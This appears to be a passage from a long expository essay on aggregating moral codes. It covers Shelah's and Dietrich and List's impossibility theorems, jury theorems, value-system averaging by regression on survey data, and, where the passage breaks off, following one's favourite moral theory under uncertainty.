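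Suppose the averaging function is majority vote among three people, with the first person's choice prevailing when all three differ. Since the class is symmetric, some of its functions choose a from Y. Let e be the one that agrees with c in the most other menus. If e and c still differ in some other menu Z, look for a third function d in the class that chooses a from Y but disagrees with e about Z. Then merge c, e and d:

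- In Y, e and d outvote c, so the result is a.
- In Z, d does not side with e, so c's choice prevails.
- In every menu where c and e agree, they outvote d.

The merged function chooses a from Y and agrees with c on more menus than e does. This contradicts the assumption that e is the closest such function to c, so e differs from c only in Y. Most of the proof goes into showing that a suitable d exists. Shelah does this by relabelling options, which requires enough spare options both on and off the menu.

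Other averaging functions need preparation first. Given two rules for two people, f and g, we can form the rule f(x, g(x, y)), which returns the second person's choice y only where both f and g would. By combining relabelled copies of one rule in this way, Shelah can usually shrink the second person's influence to a single menu. The first person then dictates the choice on every other menu, and the resulting rule makes the required change in one step.

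### The exceptions

With three options and menus of two, as in the flood, majority vote preserves a symmetric class made up of the two functions that come from no ranking, the cycle and its reverse. These differ in every pair, so if each member of a group has one or the other, the same people form the majority in all three situations and the group gets their function. Merging cyclic moral functions by majority vote therefore gives another cyclic function, whereas merging rankings this way can produce a function that comes from no ranking.

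Another exception occurs when each menu contains three of four options. Each function in this example splits the four options into two pairs and chooses the partner of the option missing from the menu. The options can be paired in three ways, and the three resulting functions form a symmetric class with non-dictatorial averaging functions.

When there are five or more options, Poliakov's only exceptions have menus of two. The rules that preserve them are bizarre, because the group picks whichever option has an odd number of votes among a fixed, odd-sized set of members. If two of three people vote for A and one votes for B, the group picks B. This rule preserves, for example, the class of functions in which every option wins an even number of its comparisons, because the sum of three even numbers is even. In *What aggregation rules can be classified as logical concepts?*, Polyakov (2026)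 compares the procedure to a children's counting-out game. Poliakov points out that adding the condition that an option never loses by gaining votes eliminates such rules, which leaves only dictatorships.

### What majority and plurality votes can produce

Shelah's theorem does not specify how far a given voting rule departs from the members' own patterns, but several other results do. They show that the most common rules depart as far as possible.

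David McGarvey proved in 1953 that any pattern of pairwise winners can result from majority voting among people who each rank the options. To make A beat B without affecting any other pair, we add two people. One ranks A first, B second and the remaining options in some order. The other ranks the remaining options first, in the reverse order, and then A and B. The two agree that A is better than B and cancel out on everything else. Doing this for every pair of m options takes m(m − 1) people. Shelah, in *What Majority Decisions Are Possible*, reports that later mathematicians reduced the number to the order of m/log m, which is about as low as it can go.

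Kalai asked whether the members must have rankings for majority votes to produce every choice function on pairs, and Shelah found the exact condition. Majority votes among functions from any non-empty symmetric class can produce every choice function on pairs, unless all the functions in the class are balanced, meaning that each option wins exactly half of its comparisons. Rankings are not balanced, because the top option wins all of its comparisons. If the number of options is even, each option has an odd number of comparisons, so no function can be balanced and any such class can produce every choice function on pairs.

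Kalai found that majority vote within a balanced class never produces a ranking. When the options are divided into two sets, each member's votes on the comparisons between the sets split evenly. The group's combined votes therefore split evenly too, so one set cannot win every comparison. In a ranking, however, the top option beats all the others.

Donald Saari proved a similar result for plurality votes on menus of every size. If the group is large enough, plurality can produce any choice function, even when every member has a ranking. Suppose seven people vote on which group to save from the flood. Three rank the groups A-B-C, two rank them B-C-A, and two rank them C-B-A. If the boat can reach all three groups, A wins with three votes, against two each for B and C. If it can reach only A and B, B wins by four votes to three, and if it can reach only A and C, C wins by the same margin.

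*Sharp Thresholds for Monotone Non Boolean Functions and Social Choice Theory* (Kalai and Mossel, 2017) extends Saari's result to every situation-by-situation rule that meets a few conditions. The rule must always choose something that a member picked, treat the options alike, give all members equivalent roles, and never stop choosing an option because it gained a vote. For each number of options, there is a group size beyond which every such rule can produce every choice function. Knowing what the group chose from every menu but one then gives no basis for inferring the last choice. McGarvey's and Saari's theorems show only that a suitable profile exists for each pattern, and such profiles may be rare, like those that give a cycle in the flood.

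The range of possible patterns is much narrower if the group may consider more than the members' choices from the menu at hand. Arrow's independence condition lets the group's choice from a menu depend on how the members rank everything on it, including the options they reject, whereas Shelah's averaging functions use only each member's pick. The two conditions differ only for menus of more than two options. Kalai and Mossel describe a rule by Bezalel Peleg that uses the extra information. The group holds a majority vote on every pair of the m options and then, from any menu, chooses the option that beats the most others on it, with a fixed order to break ties. The result need not fit a ranking, but anyone who knows the outcomes of the m(m − 1)/2 votes can work out the group's choice from every menu. A group that doesn't decide each situation separately can therefore have a predictable moral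 function, though one less structured than a ranking.

### Which moral codes the theorem covers

Shelah, Kalai and Polyakov write about choice in general and do not discuss ethics. The application to ethics below is an inference from the theorem's conditions, not a published result.

The theorem covers consistency conditions that can be stated without naming any particular option, such as having a ranking or satisfying Brown's Dominance. The choice functions that meet such a condition form a symmetric class, whose members Poliakov describes as following a "common principle". Suppose a committee accepts any moral code that is coherent in one of these senses. Given enough options, the committee cannot guarantee that its merged code will be coherent in the same sense unless it adopts a dictatorship or stops deciding situation by situation.

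Most moral codes also depend on what the options are, whereas in a symmetric class "kill a bystander" and "tell a white lie" are interchangeable labels. If the class contains someone who will lie to avoid killing, it must also contain someone who will kill to avoid lying. Hardly anyone holds the second view, and a group might reasonably decline to guarantee coherent results for people who do. If the group excludes them, its class of admissible functions is no longer symmetric, and the theorem does not apply.

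Some asymmetric classes are easy to preserve, such as the class of functions that never choose killing when there is an alternative. If no member picks killing, it gets no votes, so a plurality vote never chooses it either. Any rule that always returns one of the members' picks also preserves this shared prohibition, whatever the members think about everything else.

But a prohibition often leaves much to disagree about. Suppose everyone ranks killing last but may rank six other options in any order. When killing is not available, those six options are interchangeable again, and Arrow's theorem applies to them. The group can agree never to kill and still need a dictator to get a coherent ranking of the rest. The flood is a similar case, because all three rescuers want to save somebody but disagree about whom.

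Agreement on content sometimes removes the problem. Poliakov gives the example of three options where everybody agrees about one pair. If Nina, Omar and Pia all ranked A above B, a majority cycle would be impossible, because both possible cycles require someone who ranks B above A. He also proves that majority voting never produces a new function when the members have only two functions between them. The same people are on each side wherever those functions differ, so the larger side always wins. A group split between one kind of utilitarian and one kind of Kantian who agree on all the facts would get the larger party's code.

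These examples do not favour any particular option, since the agreement could be about any pair and the two functions could be any two. Polyakov asks which situation-by-situation rules for pairs can preserve a collection of classes that is symmetric in this weaker sense, leaving out classes so simple that every rule preserves them. With five or more options, they are exactly the rules that treat all options alike. These rules fall into only four kinds, according to the classes they preserve: dictatorship, majority vote, the odd-number rule, and a rule for three people in which the group follows the second and third if they agree and otherwise does the opposite of what the first wants. The last rule makes sense if the first person is wrong as reliably as the other two are right.

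Whether a class is symmetric can also depend on disagreements about facts. Utilitarians who agree about how much welfare each option would produce all have the same function, so there is nothing to merge. If their estimates can differ without restriction, every ranking of the options is admissible, and Arrow's theorem applies to them even though they share the same moral principle.

Moral codes in general differ from the theorem's choice functions in two further ways. A choice function picks exactly one option, while Dietrich and List's rightness functions can permit several options or none. Poliakov suggests extending the method to choices of several options at once, but the theorem does not cover them. The theorem also assumes that all the menus draw on one pool of options, whereas many moral situations, such as deciding whether to break a promise and deciding whether to ration a drug,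 have no options in common. Any link between a moral code's verdicts in two such situations has to come from a principle that applies to both.

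## Dietrich and List's theorems on merging linked judgments

Shelah's theorem covers consistency conditions that treat all options alike, in situations that draw on one pool of options. Dietrich and List prove theorems without either restriction in *Collective Intelligence through Aggregation* (2026). In their model, a consistency condition can be any list of allowed functions, so it can treat killing or promise-breaking differently from other options, and it can link a question about promises to a question about rationing drugs.

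The paper is about judgments in general and does not discuss ethics. Its examples range from economic forecasts to animals choosing a nest site. Each member of a group has a function J from a set X of issues to a set V of values, and a set 𝒥 contains the functions that count as consistent. If we read the issues as situations and the values as options, J becomes a moral function and 𝒥 a consistency condition. Dietrich and List do not propose this reading. When a moral code leaves several options open, the values can be sets of permissible options. Every member must give a judgment on every issue, so the model excludes partial functions.

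### Consistent members, inconsistent groups

In the paper's main example, three experts estimate a country's productivity, employment and GDP for some future year. They agree that GDP is productivity multiplied by employment.

| | Productivity (euros per worker) | Employment (workers) | GDP (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116,000 | 25 million | 2,900 billion |
| Expert 2 | 87,000 | 39 million | 3,393 billion |
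| Expert 3 | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,756 billion |
| Median | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,900 billion |
| Average | 103,000 | 30 million | about 3,016 billion |

Each expert's figures are consistent, but neither the medians nor the averages are. Median productivity times median employment is 2,756 billion euros, not 2,900 billion. With the averages, the product is 3,090 billion, not 3,016 billion.

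Yes-or-no questions can cause the same trouble. Let p be the statement that greenhouse gas concentrations will exceed 650 parts per million in 2050, and q the statement that the Arctic Ocean will be ice-free.

| Statement | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| If p then q | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| q | Yes | No | No | No |

The majority accepts p and "if p then q" but rejects q, which follows from them. *The theory of judgment aggregation* (List 2009) gives an example with the same pattern, where p is "we can afford a budget deficit" and q is "we should increase spending on health care". A government that followed the majority on each question would accept both reasons for increasing the spending but refuse to increase it.

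The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager pointed out this problem in 1986. In their example, three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract, which requires both that a contract forbade some act and that the defendant did it. One judge accepts both points, another accepts only the first, and the third accepts only the second. A majority accepts each point, but a majority also rejects liability. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), List and Pettit proved that the problem is not limited to majority voting. If a group judges two statements and their conjunction, no rule can accept every profile, count the members equally, decide every statement in the same way from the votes on that statement alone, and always give complete and consistent results. Other researchers then extended the result to many more sets of yes-or-no questions. The 2026 paper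 extends it to variables with many values, including cases like the GDP forecast, where one variable is a function of two others.

### The first theorem

Dietrich and List consider six conditions on an aggregation rule:

- The rule accepts every profile of consistent functions (universality).
- The group's function is always consistent (collective rationality).
- It makes no difference which member holds which function (anonymity).
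- Suppose the group splits into two camps, each backing one complete function. If a camp wins with one of these functions, it would also win if the camps swapped functions (pairwise neutrality).
- The group's answer on an issue depends only on the members' answers on that issue (issuewise independence). This makes it a situation-by-situation rule.
- If a member switches to the group's function, the group's function stays the same (reinforcement monotonicity).

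Theorem 1 states that no rule meets all six when the issues are "non-simple". Issues are non-simple if they include a set of three or more answers that is inconsistent but becomes consistent when any one answer is removed. The three figures in the median forecast form such a set, because any two of them are possible together but all three are not.

The three rescue choices also meet this definition if a moral function has to come from a ranking. The answers A over B, B over C, and C over A are inconsistent together, but the first two fit Nina's ranking, A-B-C, the last two fit Omar's, and the first and third fit Pia's. If any pattern of choices counts as a moral function, no set of answers is inconsistent, so the problem is simple and majority vote meets all six conditions.

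Three is the critical number because any two majorities share at least one member. That member holds both majority answers, so two majority answers to yes-or-no questions cannot contradict each other if every member is consistent. Three majorities may have no member in common. Suppose a moral code only has to treat each pair of similar cases alike, so that anyone who permits lying to a murderer must also permit lying to a kidnapper. If an odd number of people each meet this requirement, their majority vote will always meet it too.

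The rules that Dietrich and List compare fail different conditions when a problem is non-simple:

| Aggregation rule | Conditions it can fail |
|---|---|
| Most common answer on each issue | Collective rationality |
| Median on each issue | Collective rationality |
| Average on each issue | Collective rationality, reinforcement monotonicity |
| Dictatorship | Anonymity |
| Most common complete function | Issuewise independence |
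| Consistent function closest to the members' functions | Issuewise independence |

Averaging fails the last condition because any change in one member's number changes the average. If two people answer 10 and two answer 20, the average is 15. If one person then changes their answer from 10 to 15, the average rises to 16.25, even though that person has just adopted the group's answer.

Theorem 1 applies to more consistency conditions than Shelah's theorem but requires more of the aggregation rule. A moral code that treats killing differently from everything else can still fall under Theorem 1 if its consistency condition links three or more verdicts in the required way. A ban on killing alone is not enough, because a single verdict can violate it.

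Dietrich and List regard the first four conditions as hard to give up. Pairwise neutrality seems harder to defend in ethics than in forecasting, since a group might reasonably require more votes to permit killing than to forbid it. Dietrich and List consider issuewise independence and reinforcement monotonicity more open to dispute, since the experts' views on productivity and employment seem relevant to GDP. They keep both conditions mainly because these protect the group from dishonest voting.

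### Honest and dishonest answers

Suppose three people have to decide what share of their income rich people should give away. Their honest answers are 5, 10 and 30 percent, so the average is 15. If the third person reports 75 instead of 30, the average becomes 30, which is what this person wanted.

With the median, the honest answers give 10. The third person can report 75, or any other number above 10, without changing the result, and a report below 10 would lower it. Similarly, the first person can change the result only by reporting a number above 10, which would raise it. The second person already has their preferred answer, so none of the three can gain by lying.

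Dietrich and List call a rule manipulable if a member who disagrees with the group's answer on some issue can move that answer towards their own by misreporting their views on that issue or others. By Theorem 2, a rule that accepts every profile and that nobody can manipulate must meet issuewise independence and reinforcement monotonicity. Theorems 1 and 2 together give Theorem 3, that in a non-simple problem every rule that meets the first four conditions is manipulable. Taking the median on each issue avoids manipulation only because it sometimes gives inconsistent results.

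These two theorems assume that the values have an order, since otherwise an answer could not move towards someone's view. Tax rates have an order, and so do verdicts such as "forbidden", "permitted" and "required". The options "save A", "save B" and "save C" do not, so the theorems apply to the flood only when the boat can reach just two groups at a time. The median needs only an order, but an average also needs a scale of measurement. For example, averaging experts' estimates of an earthquake's severity gives different results on a linear and a logarithmic scale.

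Whether people would lie depends on what they know about the other votes and whether they care about being truthful. In a vote on moral codes, a utilitarian may think a false report is right if it saves lives, while someone who thinks lying is always wrong will answer honestly. A manipulable rule therefore tends to give more influence to codes that permit strategic lying.

### Four ways out and what they cost

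A group can stop merging situation by situation and instead use a premise-based rule, voting on some questions and deriving the answers to the others. The economic panel could multiply the medians for productivity and employment, which gives a GDP of 2,756 billion euros. It could also start from the medians for productivity and GDP, which would put employment at 27.4 million instead of 26 million. Dietrich and List note that it may be unclear which variables should come first in a complex system such as the economy or the climate.

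In the flood, the order of the votes again determines the result. If the crew votes first on A against B and then on B against C, A must come before C, and the group gets Nina's ranking. Starting with other pairs gives Omar's or Pia's, so whoever sets the order decides which of the three moral codes the group adopts.

When the judgments are moral, the group has to decide whether to vote on general principles or on particular cases. People often disagree about this, because some are surer of their principles and others of their verdicts. As List and Pettit put it, "One individual's conclusion may be another's premise." They also describe three workers deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each thinks the sacrifice is worthwhile only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss is bearable. Each worker rejects a different one of these claims and so opposes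 the sacrifice. But two of the three workers accept each claim, so a vote on the claims would commit the group to the sacrifice.

Voters can also manipulate premise-based rules. In the contract case, a vote on the two points makes the defendant liable. List points out that the judge who accepts only that the defendant did the act can prevent that verdict by pretending to reject that point too.

Another solution is a distance-based rule, which picks a consistent function with the smallest total distance from the members' functions. The distance between two functions can be a measure such as the number of situations in which they differ. For a single numerical issue, minimizing the sum of the absolute differences gives the median, and minimizing the sum of their squares gives the average.

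In the flood, any two of Nina, Omar and Pia disagree in two situations. Choosing any of their rankings therefore gives a total distance of 4, and each of the other three possible rankings gives 5. The majority's cycle would give only 3, but it isn't a ranking, so the rule produces a three-way tie that the group has to break in some other way.

Counting differences also treats every disagreement as equally serious, so a function that differs from someone's only on a white lie is as distant as one that differs only on a killing. The group can give the disagreement about killing more weight, but how much more is a moral question on which its members may disagree. The result also depends on which situations are listed, since ten slightly different cases about lying count ten times. Slavkovik warns that merging linked judgments takes a great deal of computation, so the rule may be hard to carry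 out. Because the group's answer in one situation depends on the members' answers in others, Theorem 2 implies that people can manipulate the rule.

A group might instead accept occasional inconsistency, which may seem tolerable because majority cycles are rare when three people rank three groups. Filmus, Lifshitz and colleagues (2019), in *AND Testing and Robust Judgement Aggregation*, studied whether some rule could make inconsistency rare in groups of any size. As in the contract case, the group answers two yes-or-no questions and a third whose answer must be yes exactly when the first two are both yes. The researchers assume that every member answers the first two questions at random. They show that if a rule treats all three questions alike and is almost always consistent, it almost always gives the same answer as either a rule that ignores the votes or an "oligarchy", under which the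 group says yes only if every member of some fixed set does.

Majority vote is not close to either, and it does badly on this test. In a large group, each of the first two questions gets a majority of yes votes about half the time, so both do about a quarter of the time. But only about a quarter of the members say yes to both questions, so the third almost never gets a majority. The group is therefore inconsistent about a quarter of the time. Real people do not answer at random, and a group whose members mostly agree will be inconsistent less often.

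If the fixed set includes everyone, the oligarchy is a unanimity rule and counts all members equally. A court that convicts only when every judge accepts both points is always consistent, but it gives up pairwise neutrality by favouring acquittal. That bias may suit a court, but it is less attractive when either answer could do serious harm.

How much inconsistency matters depends on what the group does with its judgments. The rescue crew can follow a majority cycle as long as only two groups are within the boat's reach at a time. A government also has to justify its decisions to citizens, and List cites the philosopher Philip Pettit's argument that people cannot properly contest or justify inconsistent collective decisions. If a government accepts both reasons for treating a patient and then refuses treatment, the patient has a fair complaint.

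A group can avoid contradictions by leaving some questions open. If the largest minimal inconsistent set has k answers, the group stays consistent by accepting only answers that more than (k − 1)/k of its members support. For three linked questions, this means more than two-thirds, because any three majorities of that size share a member. But in the flood, each majority is exactly two-thirds, so the crew would get no instructions. On moral questions, such a rule favours whatever happens when the group does nothing, and a small minority can keep an unjust practice in place.

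The last way out is to restrict which profiles are allowed. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, proposed unidimensional alignment, which requires that the members can stand in a line so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no. With an odd number of members, the majority then always agrees with the person in the middle, so its views are consistent because that person's are. The 2026 paper uses a similar condition for numbers, where for any two members, one must give answers at least as high as the other's on every issue. The economists violate it because Expert 2 has the lowest figure for productivity and the highest for employment.

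A group setting sentences for several crimes might meet the condition if its members differ only in how strict they are. Moral views often don't line up this way, since someone can be strict about lying and permissive about euthanasia. Nina, Omar and Pia can't be lined up either, because each is outvoted on one pair and would have to stand at an end, and a line has only two ends. The group could exclude people whose views don't fit, but it would then be silencing some of its members to make the majority's judgments consistent.

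### Condorcet's theorem and the median

The conditions so far concern how the group's function relates to the members' functions, not whether any of them are right. In 1907, Francis Galton reported that about 800 people at an English agricultural fair had guessed the weight of an ox. The median guess was 1,207 pounds, and the true weight was 1,198. Condorcet had already worked out the mathematics for yes-or-no questions. If voters judge independently and each has the same chance above one-half of being right, the majority of a larger group is more likely to be right, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows.

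Theorem 4 extends this to many issues with many possible values. It assumes that, given the true values, the members' judgments are independent and have the same probability distribution. It also assumes that each member is competent, meaning that on every issue they have a better than even chance of not guessing too low, and likewise of not guessing too high. The probability that the median judgment on each issue is exactly right then increases with group size and approaches 1.

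A member can be competent and still be wrong most of the time. Suppose each person has a 20 percent chance of giving the exact value, a 40 percent chance of guessing too low and a 40 percent chance of guessing too high. The median of 11 such people is right about 51 percent of the time, and the median of 101 is right about 96 percent of the time. Because the true answers are consistent with one another, contradictions between the medians also become rarer as the medians become more accurate.

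Dietrich and List call these assumptions very unrealistic. They can easily drop the assumption that everyone is equally competent, since the probability still approaches 1 if the members are competent on average. Independence is harder to defend. People read the same newspapers, hear the same witnesses and talk to each other, so a misleading report can lead many of them to the same mistake.

To deal with this, the two authors expand the description of the circumstances to include shared evidence and other common influences. Once these are held fixed, the remaining errors can be independent. But some circumstances are misleading, and we can't expect people to be right more often than not in those. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* calls this a fundamental tension, because including more common influences makes independence more plausible but makes it less plausible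 that people are competent in all circumstances.

Theorem 5 therefore assumes only a tendency to be competent. A member's chance of not guessing too low may fall below one-half in some circumstances, but it must be at least as likely to exceed one-half by any given amount as to fall short by that amount. The same applies to the chance of not guessing too high. Larger groups are still more reliable, but they no longer approach certainty. Suppose each person answering a yes-or-no question has a 60 percent chance of being right in clear cases and a 40 percent chance in misleading ones, and 70 percent of cases are clear. One person is right 54 percent of the time. A huge group is right in nearly all the clear cases and wrong in nearly all the misleading ones, so its accuracy can never exceed about 70 percent.

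### If there are moral facts, and if there are none

If moral facts exist independently of what anyone thinks, people's moral judgments can be evidence about them, and Theorem 5 gives a reason to consult many people. But a shared religion, upbringing or economic interest may mislead a whole society, as happened in societies where most free people accepted slavery. The theorem also shows that adding more people with the same background would then make the majority more likely to be wrong. Asking people from different societies might help, if their errors have different causes.

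Moral competence is much harder to check than competence at guessing an ox's weight. Someone could weigh Galton's ox and compare the guesses with the result. To test moral competence, we would need moral answers we already knew to be correct, and people who disagree about ethics may also disagree about those. Legislatures in different countries have voted in opposite ways on euthanasia. If the moral facts are the same everywhere, some of these majorities were wrong, but we can't tell which from the votes.

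Moral facts would also change the case for some of the six conditions. If some members are known to be better judges, anonymity ignores that information, and the most accurate rule for yes-or-no questions gives those members more weight. Whether to vote on premises also becomes partly an empirical question, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a group should rely on its members' judgments where they are competent. If people recognize a cruel act more reliably than they assess a general theory of cruelty, the group should vote on cases and use the verdicts to constrain its principles.

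A jury theorem needs only a correct answer that doesn't depend on the vote, so it does not require moral realism. The encyclopedia suggests that a standard a society has already constructed could provide that answer. A committee could then try to find out what its society's shared norms imply about a new medical technique, and it might do this well even if those norms are terrible by another society's standards. If moral judgments only express attitudes and cannot be correct, Theorems 4 and 5 do not apply, but the first three theorems still hold because they do not involve truth.

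In another version, each voter has a different correct answer. It might be the answer that is correct by the voter's own standards or, to extend the idea to extrapolation, what the voter would think after learning and reflecting more. The encyclopedia describes theorems showing that, under assumptions like Condorcet's, majority vote tends to find the option that is correct for most people. However, these theorems do not guarantee consistency across linked situations. In Theorem 4, contradictions become rarer because everyone is trying to find the same consistent set of facts. But if Nina, Omar and Pia each know exactly what their own standards imply, and those standards give the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, the majority cycle remains even though nobody has made a mistake.

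## The dispute over averaging value systems or choosing one

Nina, Omar and Pia could escape the cycle by drawing lots and following the winner's ranking in every flood. This would be a dictatorship, but each of them would have an equal chance of being dictator, and the group's choices would be as coherent as the winner's. Averaging looks fairer because everyone's values influence every decision. One argument against averaging is that the average of several people's values contains more internal conflict than the values of a member picked at random.

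### A network model of internal conflict

The argument treats a person's value system as a network. Each node is a value, with a strength from 0 to 1 for how firmly the person holds it. Each pair of nodes has a connection, whose weight is the correlation between the behaviours the two values recommend. The weight is 1 if they always recommend the same thing and −1 if they always recommend opposite things. Strengths differ from person to person, but the weights depend on the environment and are the same for everybody.

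If vᵢ is the strength of value i and wᵢⱼ is the weight between values i and j, the internal conflict of the system is

IC = −Σ wᵢⱼvᵢvⱼ,

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. Holding two clashing values raises IC, and holding two that agree lowers it.

Suppose the values are military duty, courage and pacifism. Duty and courage tend to agree (weight 0.5). So do courage and pacifism (0.5), since refusing to fight can take courage. Duty and pacifism tend to conflict (−0.5).

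| | Duty | Courage | Pacifism | IC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Pacifist | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Average of the two | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.375 |

In the average, the two agreeing pairs contribute 0.25 each and the clashing pair contributes −0.125, for a total of 0.375. IC is therefore −0.375, which is worse than either person's. The average is also unstable, because someone who held these values and wanted less conflict could raise either duty or pacifism to 1 and bring IC back to −0.5.

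The general result is derived algebraically. If a mixed value system takes the strength of each value from a separately drawn member, its expected IC is exactly the IC of the average. In the example, the four equally likely mixtures are the soldier's values, the pacifist's values, all three values together, and courage alone. Their ICs are −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 0, with a mean of −0.375. If evolution or reflection has made people's values fit together better than a random mixture, a member picked at random will, on average, have less internal conflict than the average of all the members' values.

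The conclusion depends entirely on that assumption. The IC of the average exceeds the members' mean IC by Σ wᵢⱼCov(vᵢ, vⱼ). The covariance is positive when people who hold value i strongly also tend to hold value j strongly. So averaging adds conflict when the same people tend to hold compatible values together, as they often do in politics. Averaging can also reduce conflict. If one person holds both duty and pacifism at full strength, another holds neither, and neither person cares about courage, their mean IC is 0.25 and the IC of their average is 0.125.

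The model also doesn't define a moral function, because it doesn't determine what someone with a given set of strengths would do in any situation. A high IC therefore doesn't identify any choices that are inconsistent with each other.

### Whether internal conflict is a fault

Disputes about abortion suggest that some internal conflict may be harmless. One side thinks abortion does terrible harm to the unborn child and a ban would be a small hardship for women. The other side thinks abortion does little harm and a ban would be a great hardship. Each position is coherent, since both of its beliefs favour the same policy. Averaging them produces the view that abortion and a ban both do considerable harm. This single value system now contains the conflict between the two groups, but it may be more accurate than either side's view. People's opinions often become coherent through biases such as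 cognitive dissonance and group polarization, which lead them to underestimate the harm done by their own side's policy.

Low internal conflict is also a poor measure of how good a value system is. A shopper who wants a loaf to be both large and cheap has conflicting values, because larger loaves cost more, but this is no reason to stop caring about price. A being that cared only about making paperclips would have no internal conflict. The formula also rewards listing the same value twice. Someone whose only value is honesty, with a weight of 1, has an IC of 0. If we list honesty and truthfulness as two values, each with a weight of 1, the same person's IC falls to −1.

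The best defence of the measure is that moral values are often rules, which are harder to trade off than size and price. A person who believes both in loving their enemies and in serving as a soldier may get contradictory instructions, and a compromise between the two may satisfy neither. This supports choosing one value system when the members' values are strict rules, but much less so when they mainly disagree about how much weight to give harms they all recognize.

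### Averaging by regression

When Abia, Serramia and Alonso wrote *Finding our common moral values* (2025), they knew of only one published method for merging whole value systems. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues introduced it in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment* (2022), and Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues developed it further in *Aggregating value systems for decision support* (2024). In these papers, a value system includes a person's priorities among values and their interpretation of each value, meaning how far they think each action promotes it. The method merges the interpretations and the priorities separately.

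Both steps are regressions, which look for the numbers that fit the members' numbers with the least error. If member i's number is xᵢ and their weight in the group is wᵢ, the group's number x minimizes

Σ wᵢ|xᵢ − x|ᵖ.

The person running the procedure chooses p, which can be anything from 1 to infinity. As in the distance-based rules, p = 1 gives the median and p = 2 the ordinary average. As p grows, large disagreements count for more. At p = ∞ only the largest one matters, so the answer is halfway between the extremes. For the three people who thought that the rich should give away 5, 10 and 30 percent of their income, that is 17.5 percent.

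Lera-Leri and colleagues call p = 1 utilitarian because it minimizes the total disagreement, and p = ∞ egalitarian because it minimizes the largest disagreement between any member and the result. At p = ∞, the number of people who hold each view doesn't affect the result. If a thousand people answered 5 and one answered 30, the result would still be 17.5.

They tried the method on 34 countries in the European Values Study, a large survey. They measured a country's priority for "religiosity" over "permissiveness" as the share of its people who considered religion important in their lives. The merged priority depended on p and on whether larger countries were given more weight.

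| p | Religiosity, countries weighted equally | Religiosity, countries weighted by population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.504 | 0.444 |
| 2 | 0.535 | 0.495 |
| 3 | 0.548 | 0.521 |
| ∞ | 0.580 | 0.580 |

When countries are weighted by population, the combined European result favors permissiveness if p is 1 or 2 and religiosity if p is 3 or more. The figure of 0.580 is the midpoint between Georgia at 0.94 and Czechia at 0.22, and no other country affects it. The data don't determine which p to use, so the person who chooses p may also decide the outcome.

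The egalitarian extreme can also leave much of the answer undetermined. The countries differ most over how non-religious people judge parenting by same-sex couples, with scores ranging from −0.85 in Azerbaijan to 0.70 in Iceland on a scale from −1 to 1. The best possible merged score is therefore about 0.775 away from both. Non-religious people's views on divorce differ less, and any merged score for divorce between −0.01 and 0.32 keeps every country within 0.775. This is probably why the merged divorce score is 0.234 in the 2022 paper and 0.159 in the 2024 paper.

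The other trial used responses from 795 residents of Súdwest-Fryslân, a Dutch municipality, who had divided points among six energy policies and explained their choices. The researchers estimated how each resident ranked five values and which values they considered relevant to each policy. With p = 2, cost-effectiveness ranked first, nature and landscape ranked second, and the other three values tied. With p = ∞, all five values tied.

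The results on relevance were even less informative. A resident's entry was 1 if a value was relevant to a policy and 0 if it was not. No link had majority support, and the most common one, between leadership and having the municipality take charge, had only 45.2 percent. With p = 1, every entry in the merged table was therefore 0, and no value counted as relevant to any policy. With p = ∞, every entry was 0.5. Only the ordinary average preserved the differences between the policies.

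Abia and colleagues point out that nobody has studied the method's formal properties for value systems in general. One weakness is that the formula allows cycles. For any finite p, it merges each number separately, so the method is a situation-by-situation rule. Suppose Nina, Omar and Pia rank three values instead of three groups of people, and each comparison is 1 or 0. With p = 1, the method reproduces the majority cycle. With p = 2, the cycle remains because each value beats the next by two-thirds to one-third. At p = ∞, every comparison is a tie. Neither trial could have revealed this, because the European one had only two values and the Dutch one merged positions in a ranking, which cannot form a cycle.

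Averaging interpretations also causes problems. In an example from Abia and colleagues, two people both put security first, but one thinks it requires widespread gun ownership and the other thinks it requires strict gun control. The merged system puts security first but interprets it in a way that neither person accepts. Abia and colleagues suggest, as one remedy, splitting the value into public and private security before merging.

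Another remedy is to produce several agreements instead of one. In *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026) let each member set a limit on how far they will move from their own value system, and look for groups that can agree within those limits. With data on 876 participants in the Dutch consultation, the loosest limits produced one group, moderate limits eight, and the tightest 45, many of which contained only one person. Members ended up closer to their group's value system than to the single value system produced by the regression method. This is unsurprising, since a person alone in a group doesn't have to compromise. One of the eight groups ranked becoming an energy supplier for the whole country first, and another ranked it last. Separate agreements may suit a municipality that can adopt different policies in different districts, but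 they don't help a rescue crew that has one boat and must agree on where to send it.

### Following one theory at a time

The choice between averaging and picking one also arises for a single person who is unsure which moral theory is true. Each theory corresponds to a member of a group, and the person's credence (degree of belief) in it corresponds to that member's share of the vote. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson (2022) examines My Favourite Theory, the rule of always following the theory in which one has the most credence. He had earlier defended this rule with Olle Torpman.

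A familiar objection to following one's favourite theory is that which theory is the favourite depends on how theories are counted. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, imagine someone with 10 percent credence in egoism and 9 percent in each of ten versions of utilitarianism. Egoism is then the favourite theory, even if all ten versions condemn what it recommends. Gustafsson thinks a suitable principle for counting theories can deal with this, but he has since found a problem he considers more serious.

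Suppose Ruth has equal credence in two theories, T₁ and T₂. She knows that a new argument will soon raise her credence in one of them to 60 percent, and she thinks it equally likely to favour either. She will then have to choose between two options, "up" and "down", whose values depend on which theory the argument favours.

| | Up, according to T₁ | Up, according to T₂ | Down, according to either theory |
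|---|---|---|---|
| The argument favours T₁ | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| The argument favours T₂ | 1 | 5 | 4 |

Under My Favourite Theory, Ruth should go up in both cases, because the theory she finds more credible in each one assigns 5 to going up and 4 to going down.

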